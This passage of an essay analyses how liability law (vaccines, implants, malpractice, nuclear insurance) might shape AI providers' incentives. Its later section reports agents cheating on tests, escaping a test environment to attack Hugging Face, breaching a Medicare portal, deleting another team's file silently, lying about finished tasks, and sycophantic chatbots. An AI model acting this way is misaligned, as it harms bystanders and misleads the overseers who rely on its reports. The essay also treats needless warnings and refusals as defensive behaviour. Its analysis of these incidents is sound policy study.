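The Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998 protected companies that supplied raw materials and components if their products were not defective and they took no part in designing, testing or making the implant. Implant makers remained liable. After four or five years, American implant patenting returned to its earlier level relative to other devices. The Act probably helped, but implant makers had also been looking for new materials and offering suppliers better insurance, so the recovery is weaker evidence of liability's effect than the decline.

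### Moderate and very high liability costs

These industries attracted attention because their liability costs became extreme. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, studied American manufacturing more broadly. Higher liability costs were associated with more product innovation when those costs were low to moderate, but with less when they were very high. At the average cost in the sample, liability raised research spending relative to company size by 15%. The link was stronger for research on products than for research on manufacturing processes, as one would expect if companies were trying to design safer products.

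This is the closest thing to a measurement of the trade-off between mitigation and exit, and it has the predicted shape. But it compares different companies during the 1980s, so causation may partly run the other way. A company that launches many new products spends more on research and may also pay more for liability insurance. Research spending is also only a proxy for safety, since a company can spend it on features unrelated to preventing accidents.

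*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2026), a newer study of leading medical device companies, found a milder effect than the study of implants did. When companies were sued over one type of device, they and their competitors introduced fewer new products of that type. The study found no decline in new products of other types and no slowdown in patenting. Ordinary lawsuits against manufacturers may therefore harm innovation much less than the sudden loss of a shared supplier.

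### Which conditions AI providers meet

In their study of implants, Galasso and Luo suggest that the same problem could naturally arise in artificial intelligence. They expect suppliers to withdraw when three conditions hold. First, a large company sells an essential input to many markets and can drop a risky one. Second, many of its customers are small companies that would go bankrupt if their products caused serious harm. Third, the risks are too uncertain for the supplier and its customers to insure them fully or divide them by contract.

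A developer that sells access to its model to a medical startup meets all three conditions reasonably well. The developer has customers in many industries, the startup has few assets, and neither company can predict every harmful answer. If the startup's product injured patients and the startup then failed, those patients would have the same reason to sue the developer as Vitek's patients had to sue DuPont.

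However, DuPont didn't design the jaw implants, so it could do almost nothing to make them safer. An AI developer can make its model safer, and liability can lead it either to do so or to withdraw the model. The 1998 Act made a similar distinction by protecting only suppliers that took no part in design or testing. By that standard, a company that makes the chips for an AI system has a much stronger case for protection than the model's developer.

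AI providers rarely publish their revenue by subject, so it is less clear how much they earn from risky uses. OpenAI's health feature suggests that a provider may want to keep its health business, whereas DuPont stood to lose only a few thousand dollars in sales. Smaller uses, such as a specialized tool for a rare disease, are more likely to disappear.

Supply is also less concentrated than it was for vaccines in 1986. Several companies offer advanced models, and their customers can often switch between them more easily than an implant maker could replace a polymer. This helps if one provider leaves because of its own lawsuits, but much less if every provider faces the same legal risk, as the chemical companies did. Open-weight models would remain, but they might be a riskier substitute, as kit planes were for factory-built aircraft.

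An AI provider that runs a model on its own computers has a clear advantage over aircraft makers because it can retire the model after a year or two, while Cessna could not recall the planes it had sold in the 1940s. Claims over the model's past answers can still arrive late, but a retired model produces no new answers. Providers of open-weight models lack this advantage because people can keep running copies for as long as they like.

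Cessna and DuPont each gave up a risky product and kept the rest of their business, so high damages are more likely to make a large AI provider refuse certain subjects or customers than close. Small companies that sell only one risky product have no other business to keep. A large provider could also reverse its decision quickly by changing a filter, whereas Cessna needed about two years to restart production after the law changed. The specialized companies that had relied on the provider's model might take much longer to recover, as implant makers did.

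## Medical practice and nuclear power: did liability make the service safer?

Lawsuits helped push companies out of vaccines, light aircraft and implant materials. Their departure would be easier to accept if the threat of paying also prevented injuries. American medicine is the best place to test whether it did, because states have repeatedly changed how much injured patients can recover, and one large group of patients can't sue at all.

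### How much of the cost reaches doctors

American doctors are liable only for negligence, which courts judge against professional standards. Patients have sued 31% of physicians at some point in their careers, and more than 70% of those claims led to no payment, according to Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*

The legal scholar Nora Freeman Engstrom reported in Jotwell in 2015 that about 2% of negligently injured patients sue, and that one in six valid claims goes unpaid. On those figures, about one negligent injury in sixty leads to payment. If each award exactly covers the harm, H, the average liability cost per negligent injury, L, is about a sixtieth of H.

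Insurers pay most of the damages. They set premiums by specialty and area, so a careless surgeon usually pays the same as a careful one nearby. Doctors still bear the stress and lost time of a lawsuit, and their reputations suffer because every payment goes into a federal database that hospitals can search. Currie and MacLeod (2006), in *First Do No Harm?*, infer that doctors should care much more about whether patients sue than about how much they win.

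### Births before and after tort reform

Tort reform usually means laws that restrict injury claims. Some cap noneconomic damages, which limits what patients can recover for harms such as pain and suffering. Others restrict joint and several liability, so that a patient can collect the full damages only from a defendant who bears a large share of the blame, typically at least half.

Currie and MacLeod studied a 10% sample of birth certificates from 1989 to 2001 in states that changed these laws. They compared births in the same counties before and after each change, adjusting for national trends, trends in each state and differences between mothers.

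| Outcome | After a cap on noneconomic damages | After limits on joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Cesarean sections | about 5% more | about 7% fewer |
| Preventable complications | 6% more | 13% fewer |
| Complications doctors can rarely prevent | no effect | no effect |
| Newborns in poor condition (low Apgar score) | no effect | no effect |

Doctors who feared lawsuits less performed more cesareans, though most people would expect fewer. Doctors earned roughly twice as much from a cesarean as from a normal delivery, so some were probably operating for the money, and the fear of being sued restrained them. Limits on joint and several liability led to fewer cesareans because they tied what a doctor might owe more closely to that doctor's own mistakes.

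Cesareans fell in the twelve months before courts struck down caps, which supports this explanation. When a court strikes down a cap, patients injured while it was in force can claim the larger sums, so doctors who expect the ruling have a reason to change their practice before it comes. The evidence that caps increase complications is weaker, because it became less certain when the economists left out Pennsylvania, Illinois or Texas.

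Later research has supported the finding on joint and several liability more strongly than the one on caps. Courtemanche and Garuccio count six results in which limits on joint and several liability improved the quality of obstetric care, three with no clear effect and none in which care got worse. For caps, five studies found no clear effect on cesareans, at least in their main sample or an important subgroup. The results on joint and several liability are a problem for the proposal in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* to make AI companies jointly and severally liable, because a company that expects to pay for other people's mistakes may gain less by avoiding its own.

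### Patients who can't sue

American military law removes some malpractice awards altogether, rather than just capping them. Active-duty personnel can't sue over negligent care at military hospitals. Their relatives can, and anyone the military health system sends to a civilian hospital can sue over care there.

Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used these rules to estimate how doctors behave when their patients cannot sue. They compared active-duty patients treated on base with those treated off base, and used patients who could sue in both places to control for other differences between the hospitals. They also studied closures of base hospitals, which moved active-duty patients to places where they could sue.

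Both methods showed that immunity reduced inpatient spending by about 5%. Doctors also did 22% less diagnostic testing, according to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), which summarizes an earlier version of the study covering nearly 12 million people. Death and readmission rates showed no sign of worse care.

The economists call their evidence suggestive, and the patients were unusual. Active-duty personnel are healthier than most people, so a missed test may harm them less than it would an elderly patient. Military doctors are also more likely than other doctors to be paid a salary, so they have less reason to order tests for the fee.

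In a separate study of 1,016,606 births in military families, Frakes and Gruber found that immunity raised the number of cesareans by about 4%. Currie and MacLeod also found an increase under caps. In the MIT News article *Moving beyond “defensive medicine”*, Gruber said that doctors who worry about harm from their own actions may treat patients less, and that this can be a good thing.

### Defensive medicine and defensive answers

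Defensive medicine is care that doctors give or withhold mainly to avoid a claim. They may order tests the patient doesn't need, or avoid risky procedures and patients. A clinical review, also titled *Defensive Medicine*, reports that most estimates of the annual cost in the United States fall between $50 billion and $65 billion, less than 3% of health spending.

Doctors have some reason to think that spending more on care reduces their risk of a malpractice claim. In one study the review cites, doctors whose patients' hospital stays cost $39,379 on average had a 0.3% chance of a claim each year, compared with 1.5% for doctors whose patients' stays averaged $19,725. The two groups may differ in other ways, but a doctor deciding whether to order another scan will probably find the difference persuasive.

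An AI provider can do something similar for free by telling users to see a doctor. Suppose 1,000 people with mild headaches follow a chatbot's advice to do so, each visit costs $100, and the visits catch one serious illness. The $100,000 spent on visits is worthwhile if early treatment prevents $1 million of harm, but not if it prevents only $20,000. The provider pays for none of the visits, so it has a reason to give the advice in both cases.

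An AI provider that refuses to answer is like a doctor who turns away a risky patient. The provider loses whatever it would have earned from the answer, whereas doctors often earn a fee from an unnecessary test. Moderate liability should therefore lead to needless warnings before it leads to needless refusals. The low refusal rates in *HealMed* are consistent with this but don't prove it.

A doctor learns something about the patient even from an unnecessary test, but a standard warning under every AI answer doesn't help anyone work out which answers are wrong. People who see the warning fifty times will probably stop reading it.

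The cesarean results suggest that liability could improve a chatbot's behavior when its provider profits from acting against users' interests. A provider that earns more when people keep talking has a reason to keep them in the conversation when they should be calling an ambulance, much as an obstetrician had a reason to operate. If the provider expects to pay for the resulting harm, it has less reason to do so.

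### What the wider evidence shows

Courtemanche and Garuccio's review of tort reform is the most comprehensive so far, covering more than 100 findings. The Kentucky Hospital Association supported it with a grant. The two economists conclude that caps on noneconomic damages reduce malpractice risk and total health spending, and increase the number of doctors, without making patients worse off.

Caps on damages have no clear effect on diagnostic tests, even though these are the classic example of defensive medicine. This may not contradict the 22% fall in the military study, because a doctor in a state with a cap can still face the stress and publicity of a lawsuit, while a military doctor treating a soldier can't be sued.

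The claim that patients are no worse off is somewhat stronger than the review's evidence. Outside obstetrics, most studies found no clear change in the quality of care, but one found more deaths from medical or surgical complications. *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found more preventable injuries in hospitals after states introduced caps.

The working-paper version compared five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005 with 26 that didn't. Engstrom's Jotwell review reports that avoidable hospital injuries rose by 10–15% in the five states. The increase was gradual and most of the injuries weren't fatal, so a study that counted deaths in the first year or two after a reform would have missed it. However, the injury counts came from billing records, which leave out many injuries, and some other change in those states may have caused the increase.

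An earlier review, *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020), covered 37 studies. Outside obstetrics, fifteen of the twenty studies of deaths found no link with liability risk, and the other five found only limited evidence of one. Among twelve studies of other measures, such as safety indicators and patient satisfaction, five found a significant link in some analyses. An accompanying editorial, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), objected that the review combined minor legal changes with other measures of risk, such as premiums and claims, which may have biased it toward finding no link. Doctors often don't know their state's law, so a small change in it can hardly affect how they work.

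Together, these studies suggest that modest changes in malpractice damages are unlikely to save many lives, but they don't rule out an effect on smaller injuries. They are weaker evidence about AI providers. Most doctors don't see what their errors cost because insurance covers the claims, whereas an AI provider may pay its own claims and can calculate the cost of an error.

The standard of care that courts require of doctors may matter more than the damages they award. In *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, Frakes and Jena (2016) found signs that care improved when states held doctors to higher clinical standards, but no sign that it deteriorated after states capped damages. The improvement came in areas where care had been poor, with no detectable difference where it was already good.

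Some hospitals tell patients about errors and offer compensation, hoping to settle before anyone sues. This could raise the share of injuries that lead to payment and reduce legal fees, but a fall in lawsuits wouldn't by itself show that the hospital had become safer. Many states encourage openness by keeping a doctor's apology out of court. AARP's *Medical Malpractice* calls the effect of such laws unclear and mentions a review that found they increased the risk of liability. An AI provider that told users about its wrong answers might likewise receive claims from people who would never have noticed the errors.

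Even perfect evidence on care and spending wouldn't settle how much liability doctors should face. Courtemanche and Garuccio point out that abolishing liability might look beneficial on the measures researchers use, because those measures leave out the losses of injured patients who would get nothing.

### Did doctors leave states with high liability?

Evidence is mixed on whether capping damages increases the number of doctors, as it should if liability drives them away. Paik, Black and Hyman (2016), in *Damage Caps and the Labor Supply of Physicians*, studied nine states that adopted caps between 2002 and 2005 and found no increase in the number of doctors treating patients. Their estimates were precise enough to make a large effect unlikely. Other studies reviewed by Courtemanche and Garuccio found increases, including one in which caps attracted doctors in high-risk specialties but not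 in low-risk ones.

*Does Malpractice Liability Keep the Doctor Away?* (Matsa, 2007) helps explain the disagreement. Matsa used counts of doctors in each county from 1970 to 2000 and found that caps on malpractice damages had no effect on the supply of doctors for the average resident, but increased the number of specialists in the most remote rural areas by 10–12%. These areas make up a quarter of American counties and contain 3% of the population, according to Kellogg Insight's article on the study.

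Most doctors can pass higher premiums on to patients and keep practicing where they are. A rural specialist has fewer patients to share the cost and loses more of them when prices rise. The American Medical Association's *With noneconomic-damage caps lifted, medical liability rates jump* emphasizes that premiums rise when caps are removed, but higher premiums alone don't show that patients lose their doctors.

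The rural result resembles the withdrawal of implant materials, in which the least profitable customers lost their supply first. Matsa suggests helping rural areas directly instead of weakening liability for everyone. Weil similarly prefers targeted subsidies over reducing AI developers' liability.

### How the Price-Anderson Act works

Nuclear power combines liability with compulsory insurance and a cap on total liability. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to encourage private companies to invest in reactors. The arrangement now works in four steps.

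First, when the public is harmed, the Act channels the cost toward the plant's operator. If a supplier's faulty valve causes a leak, the victims still draw on the operator's cover. In the most serious accidents, operators also waive most defenses that depend on whether they were careful, which makes their liability close to strict.

The Price-Anderson Act requires the operator of a large reactor to buy as much liability insurance as private insurers offer, according to the text of the Act on OpenJurist. That amount has been $500 million since January 2024. It applies to each site, regardless of how many reactors are there, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

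Third, if the damage exceeds $500 million, the operators of all large reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. They pay into this second layer only after an accident, and can do so in annual installments. The Congressional Research Service (2025) counts 95 reactors in the scheme, so the second layer can raise about $15 billion.

Fourth, the Act caps total liability. The two layers come to $15.5 billion, and a 5% surcharge on the second raises this to about $16.3 billion. The operators owe nothing above the cap. Congress has promised to consider further compensation, but victims can't know in advance what it would approve.

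Leaving out the surcharge, the Act would divide the cost of three invented accidents like this:

| Damage to the public | Private insurance | Second layer | Share per reactor | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $300 million | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $5 billion | $500 million | $4.5 billion | $47 million | $0 |
| $100 billion | $500 million | $15 billion | $158 million | $84.5 billion |

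A company with one reactor pays the same amount into the second layer whether the accident is its own or another company's. Within that layer, each extra dollar of damage from its own accident costs it about one cent, and the other reactors' owners pay the remaining 99. The company also loses its reactor, which may be the stronger reason to be careful. But the other owners have a strong incentive to monitor it, and Friedman hopes to create the same incentive among AI developers.

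### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics call the cap a subsidy because the price of nuclear electricity leaves out damage above the cap. The size of the subsidy depends on how likely a very large accident is. If each reactor has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing the $100 billion accident, which would leave $84.5 billion uncovered, the subsidy is worth $84,500 per reactor per year. If the chance is one in 10,000, it is worth $8.45 million. Large accidents have been too rare for anyone to tell from experience which figure is closer.

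Defenders of the Act reply that no utility could pay $100 billion anyway. Suppose the company at fault is worth $10 billion and has no insurance. Its victims could recover at most $10 billion without the Act, but $15.5 billion with it, mostly from other utilities rather than taxpayers.

Both sides are right, because they compare the Act with different alternatives. The Act is a subsidy compared with a rule that makes operators actually pay for all the harm. Compared with bankruptcy, it gives victims more money but greatly reduces what the company at fault has to pay.

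### Did insurers make reactors safer?

The case for insurers as safety inspectors comes largely from their work with nuclear plants, which Trout (2024) describes in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool with a monopoly on insurance for harm to the public, sends specialized engineers to inspect plants and shares their recommendations with its customers. The utilities also own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

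The institute also inspects plants and passes lessons from one to the others. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute took the unusual step of sharing them with the utility's board and the federal regulator. The utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. A damages award would be unlikely to affect management so directly.

This shows that the institute had power, but not how many accidents it prevented. Every large commercial reactor in the United States belongs to the liability scheme, so there are no similar reactors outside it for comparison. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also licenses and inspects the plants and can shut them down. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the industry created the institute and the commission tightened its rules, so improvements since then could have come from either or both.

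Trout accepts that the institute's influence depended partly on peer pressure, fragile public trust and the constant threat of government action. Without those pressures, companies might find it much easier to ignore their insurer's advice.

### Would the nuclear scheme suit AI?

Trout, then an independent researcher, proposes a similar scheme for the developers of the most advanced AI models. It would cover "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. The law might define them by the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, the use of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or damage to critical infrastructure. Only the developers would be liable for these events. Their liability would be strict but capped, and they would all have to carry insurance.

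One argument for compulsory insurance is that the developers who most underestimate the danger may invest fastest and win the market. Their premiums would be based on an insurer's estimate of the danger instead of their own. Trout also expects insurers to pool their money to cover such large risks, as nuclear insurers do. A pool without competitors could pay for safety research and lobby for stricter rules without rivals benefiting for free.

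Trout mentions $200 billion as a level above which raising the liability cap would probably reduce how much AI developers offer without making them more careful. This figure is Trout's judgment rather than a measurement, and it far exceeds the cover insurers sell. If developers had to buy as much private cover as the market offered, as reactor operators do, Bauer's figures for August 2026 suggest they would get perhaps $25 million per risk, a twentieth of the cover at one nuclear site.

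The second layer would be even harder to copy. A payment of $158 million for each of 95 reactors raises $15 billion. Five AI developers would have to pay $3 billion each to raise the same sum. Reactors also tend to fail one at a time, whereas one faulty model can lead to many claims at once.

Nuclear reactors are fairly similar, stay in one place and run for decades, so engineers can apply what they learn at one plant to the next. An AI developer may replace its model within months, and people may use the same model to write advertisements, advise patients and operate a company's computers. An inspection might therefore reveal little about the version people use months later, or about a use that nobody had thought of.

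The nuclear analogy works best for a few large developers and a narrow set of disasters, which is all Trout proposes to cover. It offers little help with a wrong train date or a bad answer about chest pain. Even for disasters, the nuclear scheme relies on a regulator that can refuse a license to an uninsured plant. Compulsory insurance for AI would need a regulator that could likewise stop an uninsured developer from releasing a model.

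## Hallucination and misalignment respond differently to the same penalty

So far the travel assistant has only gotten train dates wrong. If its provider lets it book tickets, it could do a new kind of damage, such as canceling a stranger's reservation to free a seat for its user. If a court applies the same damages rule to both failures, the rule will probably work much better against wrong dates than against wrongful cancellations.

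### What makes a failure easy to penalize

Whether a penalty works depends on how often the failure happens, how large the loss is, whether a court can trace the loss to the provider, and whether the provider knows how to reduce the failure. The evidence does not fully support a simple contrast in which hallucination is common, causes small losses, and can be proved and fixed, while the reverse is true of misalignment.

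The measured rates of hallucination and misalignment overlap. GPT-5-mini got about a fifth of Kalai and colleagues' factual questions wrong. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of public safety tests that the AI security company launched in December 2026, agents cheated in 0.8% to 62.8% of runs, depending on the model. Both tests use tasks that tend to bring out failures, so neither gives the rate in ordinary use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, but nobody knows how many tasks went well in the same period, so the reports don't give a rate either.

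Most of those incidents did little damage. An AI classifier rated 40.7% of them negligible and 38.1% minor, and only 3.4% severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. The reports are unverified, and people are more likely to post about a deleted database than a misplaced file. Hallucinations probably follow a similar pattern, with thousands of harmless errors for each poisoning. But a false answer usually does harm only after a person acts on it, so that person has a chance to catch the mistake. An agent acts directly, sometimes on the property of people who don't know the agent exists. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a warning from the UK's AI Security Institute that cheating could have worse consequences even if models cheat at the same rate, because more capable models could do more harm and hide it better.

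Hallucination and misalignment differ even more in how easily they can be proved. Anyone who saves a screenshot of a false answer can compare it with the facts. The record of what an agent did is usually in logs held by the provider or operator, and the agent's own account may be worthless. In the institute's tests, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, models that had taken banned shortcuts called their behavior wrong less than half the time when asked afterwards. Courts can sometimes manage without the logs. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone. The same inference would work for a stranger's canceled reservation, provided the stranger found out that an AI agent had canceled it.

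Providers also know more about reducing hallucination than about reducing misconduct. They can have a model abstain, compare two of its answers or check an answer against its sources. The obvious remedy for misconduct is to forbid it, which *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tried with 22 models on cybersecurity tasks. The strictest instructions cut the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and four showed signs of cheating more when told not to. Some of the remaining cheating moved from searching the web for solutions to probing the systems that ran the test. However, the large spread in Gray Swan's results suggests that some developers have found ways to reduce at least the cheating that its test measures.

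### Four rulings on false outputs

Only one of the four best-known cases on false outputs ended with the claimant receiving damages, and it is the oldest. Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot said Moffatt could buy a full-fare ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, though the airline had no such policy. PYMNTS reports that in February 2024 a British Columbia tribunal called the airline's attempt to blame the chatbot "a remarkable submission". The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that the answer had led to the purchase.

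Almost everything about this case favored the claimant. Moffatt was a customer of the company that ran the chatbot, had a screenshot, and could calculate the loss by subtracting one fare from another. The tribunal also handles small claims cheaply, and few people would hire a lawyer over C$650.

The hallucination in *Walters v. OpenAI* caused no loss. The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights foundation. Riehl worked out within 90 minutes that this was untrue. Walters sued for defamation, and a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on May 19, 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes the suit as apparently the first of its kind.

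*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, gives three independent reasons why Walters lost his defamation suit against OpenAI. Riehl hadn't believed the output, and a reasonable reader who had seen ChatGPT's warnings wouldn't have either. Walters offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently. He also admitted he had suffered no actual damage. As a fallback, he argued that releasing a chatbot known to hallucinate is itself negligent. The court replied that this rule would amount to strict liability, because OpenAI could not operate ChatGPT at all without paying for every mistake, "no matter the care it took".

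The court gave OpenAI credit for its efforts to reduce hallucination, which its expert called industry-leading and Walters didn't dispute. Giving that credit rewards mitigation, as a negligence rule should. But according to Goldman's blog, OpenAI more or less sets the industry's standard, so it may always meet that standard, while smaller companies may not. The decision comes from a trial court and doesn't bind courts elsewhere.

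The Hangzhou Internet Court reached a similar result. In June 2025 a user asked a chatbot about a university for a sibling's application, according to Li (2026), in *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*. The chatbot gave false information about a campus, insisted that it was right, promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and invited the user to sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued for nearly 10,000 yuan, according to CADE's *Chinese court rules AI developer not automatically liable for hallucination errors*.

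In January 2026 the court dismissed the claim. Cai's *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* summarizes the court's three findings. First, an AI is not a legal person, so its promise didn't bind the provider. Second, a chatbot is a service, not a product, so the user had to prove fault. Third, the provider had warned of the chatbot's limits and taken steps against hallucination, so it wasn't at fault, and the user hadn't shown actual harm. The court also warned that strict liability could hinder innovation, according to Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations*. Neither side appealed, and the lawyer Ivy Liang of Gowling WLG describes the judgment as final.

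Google fared worse in Munich. In January 2026, its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, described a publishing house as known for dubious business practices and linked it to companies with which it had no connection. The first article they cited didn't mention the publisher. The publisher's lawyers complained on February 2, but a similar text still appeared eight days later. In a judgment dated May 28, 2026, the Munich Regional Court ordered Google to stop repeating most of the claims.

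PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* explains why a Munich court denied Google the usual protection for search engines. The Overviews had their own wording and structure. They also contained claims that none of the linked pages made, so nobody would be responsible for those claims if Google weren't. Google argued that informed users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court answered that the feature would lose much of its use if people had to check every link. It also found that Google could have compared the Overview with its sources.

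Warnings helped the providers in Georgia and Hangzhou but not Google in Munich. The Hangzhou claimant was a user who had received the warning, while the Munich publishers were outsiders whose reputation suffered if other people believed the summary. Walters, the Georgia claimant, was also an outsider, but the only person who read the output about him didn't believe it, which will be rare in defamation cases.

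The Munich publishers received no damages, but Google must pay 80% of the court costs and could be fined up to €250,000 for each repetition. So L was close to zero for the original falsehood and very high for any repetition. That gives Google a strong reason to correct its system's output about these publishers, perhaps just by showing no Overview for their names, but a much weaker reason to correct its output about other companies. Google said it would appeal, according to ASIS International.

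### Deaths that families attribute to chatbots

The wrongful-death suits have the opposite problem. Nobody doubts that the loss is enormous, and the dispute is about what caused it.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had reported suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Even if both statements are true, ChatGPT could still have made his death more likely. A court can easily compare a fare policy with a chatbot's account of it, but it has no similar way to find out what Raine would have done without ChatGPT.

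A single set of conversations can raise separate questions of cause. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his delusions. Her estate sued in state court and his in federal court. In April 2026 the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to halt the federal suit. He reasoned that whether the model encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death isn't necessarily the same question as whether it caused Soelberg's suicide, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

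The number of cases has grown quickly. At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 suits against OpenAI (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). By late July there were about two dozen, and lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). The judge was still planning how to handle them, and the litigation could last for years. In September, people who had been present at a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed 30 more complaints, which accuse OpenAI's executives of putting the company's image ahead of public safety (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026).

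In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of a suit against Character.AI over the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, the classification that the Hangzhou court rejected. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle with several families, including Setzer's. Paying a settlement gives the two companies a reason to be careful, but because the terms are secret, other providers can't learn from it how large L is or which precautions would have avoided the payment.

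Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, mainly for claiming that its products were safe when they were not, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Their examples include suicides, delusions, dangerous medical advice and bad tax advice. Because the main charge concerns what OpenAI told the public, the states may not have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death. But a company can avoid this kind of liability by promising less, without changing its model.

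### Agents that acted without authority

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI confirmed five days later that its agents were responsible.

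A month earlier, an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the government didn't learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

For both victims, the main harms are the work of investigating the breach and securing the system again, and the worry about what the agent might have copied. Neither lost a sum that a court could simply look up. If compensation covers only the investigation and the security work, it may be very small, even when the same behavior could have exposed millions of medical records. A victim that learns of a breach three months late also has to rely heavily on the provider's records.

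OpenAI has admitted that its agents attacked Hugging Face, but an American claimant would probably still have to prove that the company was careless in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding them. More than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident, according to Axios. The October suits cite the incident, and Iowa's includes a separate count about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. Public authorities may therefore matter more than private victims in these cases, since they can pursue a company for dangerous conduct even when it did little damage.

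### A flattering chatbot and a lying agent

Some failures don't fit either category. Suppose a man tells a chatbot he believes his neighbors are poisoning him. If the chatbot invents a laboratory report, that is a hallucination. If it praises his instincts and tells him to trust nobody, it may do just as much harm without stating any fact that could be checked. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a similar suit, in which a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

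As with hallucination, a chatbot's flattery is recorded in the conversation, and developers can measure the tendency. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0% on Gray Swan's sycophancy test. But it is hard to prove that flattery caused a death, and flattery may be profitable. The eight states allege that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitation of human emotion to keep people engaged. Even a small penalty discourages errors like a wrong train date, because no company gains much from them, but a penalty for flattery has to exceed whatever the flattery earns to have the same effect.

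An agent that lies about having finished a task produces a false output, but the usual remedies for hallucination are unlikely to help. The agent isn't guessing at a missing fact, since the record of its own steps shows that the work is unfinished. Its developer has to change how it trains and checks agents, as it would for any other cheating. For damages, however, the lie is closer to a hallucination such as a wrong date, because the customer didn't get the work they paid for, can often check whether it was done, and could be content with a refund.

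The loss is harder to recover when the agent says nothing. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, which Faisal describes, an agent had to free up storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A penalty for false statements would not apply here, and a refund would not address the harm, since the user got the space and the other team bore the loss.

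The epilepsy case shows that measuring accuracy isn't enough in medicine. According to Law360, the parents also allege that ChatGPT was in effect practicing medicine without a license. A schedule for reducing medication could be accurate in every sentence and still be dangerous to give to someone no doctor was monitoring.

### How one penalty misdirects effort

The travel assistant illustrates how these differences affect a provider's incentives. In a million tasks, it gives 2,000 wrong dates, each of which costs someone $30. It also cancels two strangers' reservations, each time ruining a business trip or a wedding at a cost of $30,000. Each type of failure therefore causes $60,000 of harm. One in ten victims of a wrong date is compensated, but only one in a hundred victims of a cancellation is, because most never find out what happened. As before, each reduction of either failure by a factor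 of e costs $1 per 1,000 tasks, or $1,000 per million. Assume that booking fees are high enough to keep the service open.

| Award for each proven failure | Wrong dates left | Cancellations left | Harm from wrong dates | Harm from cancellations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,000 | 2 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| The harm | 333 | 2 | $10,000 | $60,000 |
| Ten times the harm | 33 | 0.33 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
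| Ten times for dates, a hundred times for cancellations | 33 | 0.03 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

*All figures are per million tasks.*

If awards equal the harm, the provider removes five-sixths of the wrong dates. It does nothing about the two cancellations, because it expects to pay only $600 for them, less than the $1,000 cost of the first mitigation step. A regulator who looked at error rates would think the penalty had worked very well, although more than half of the original harm remains.

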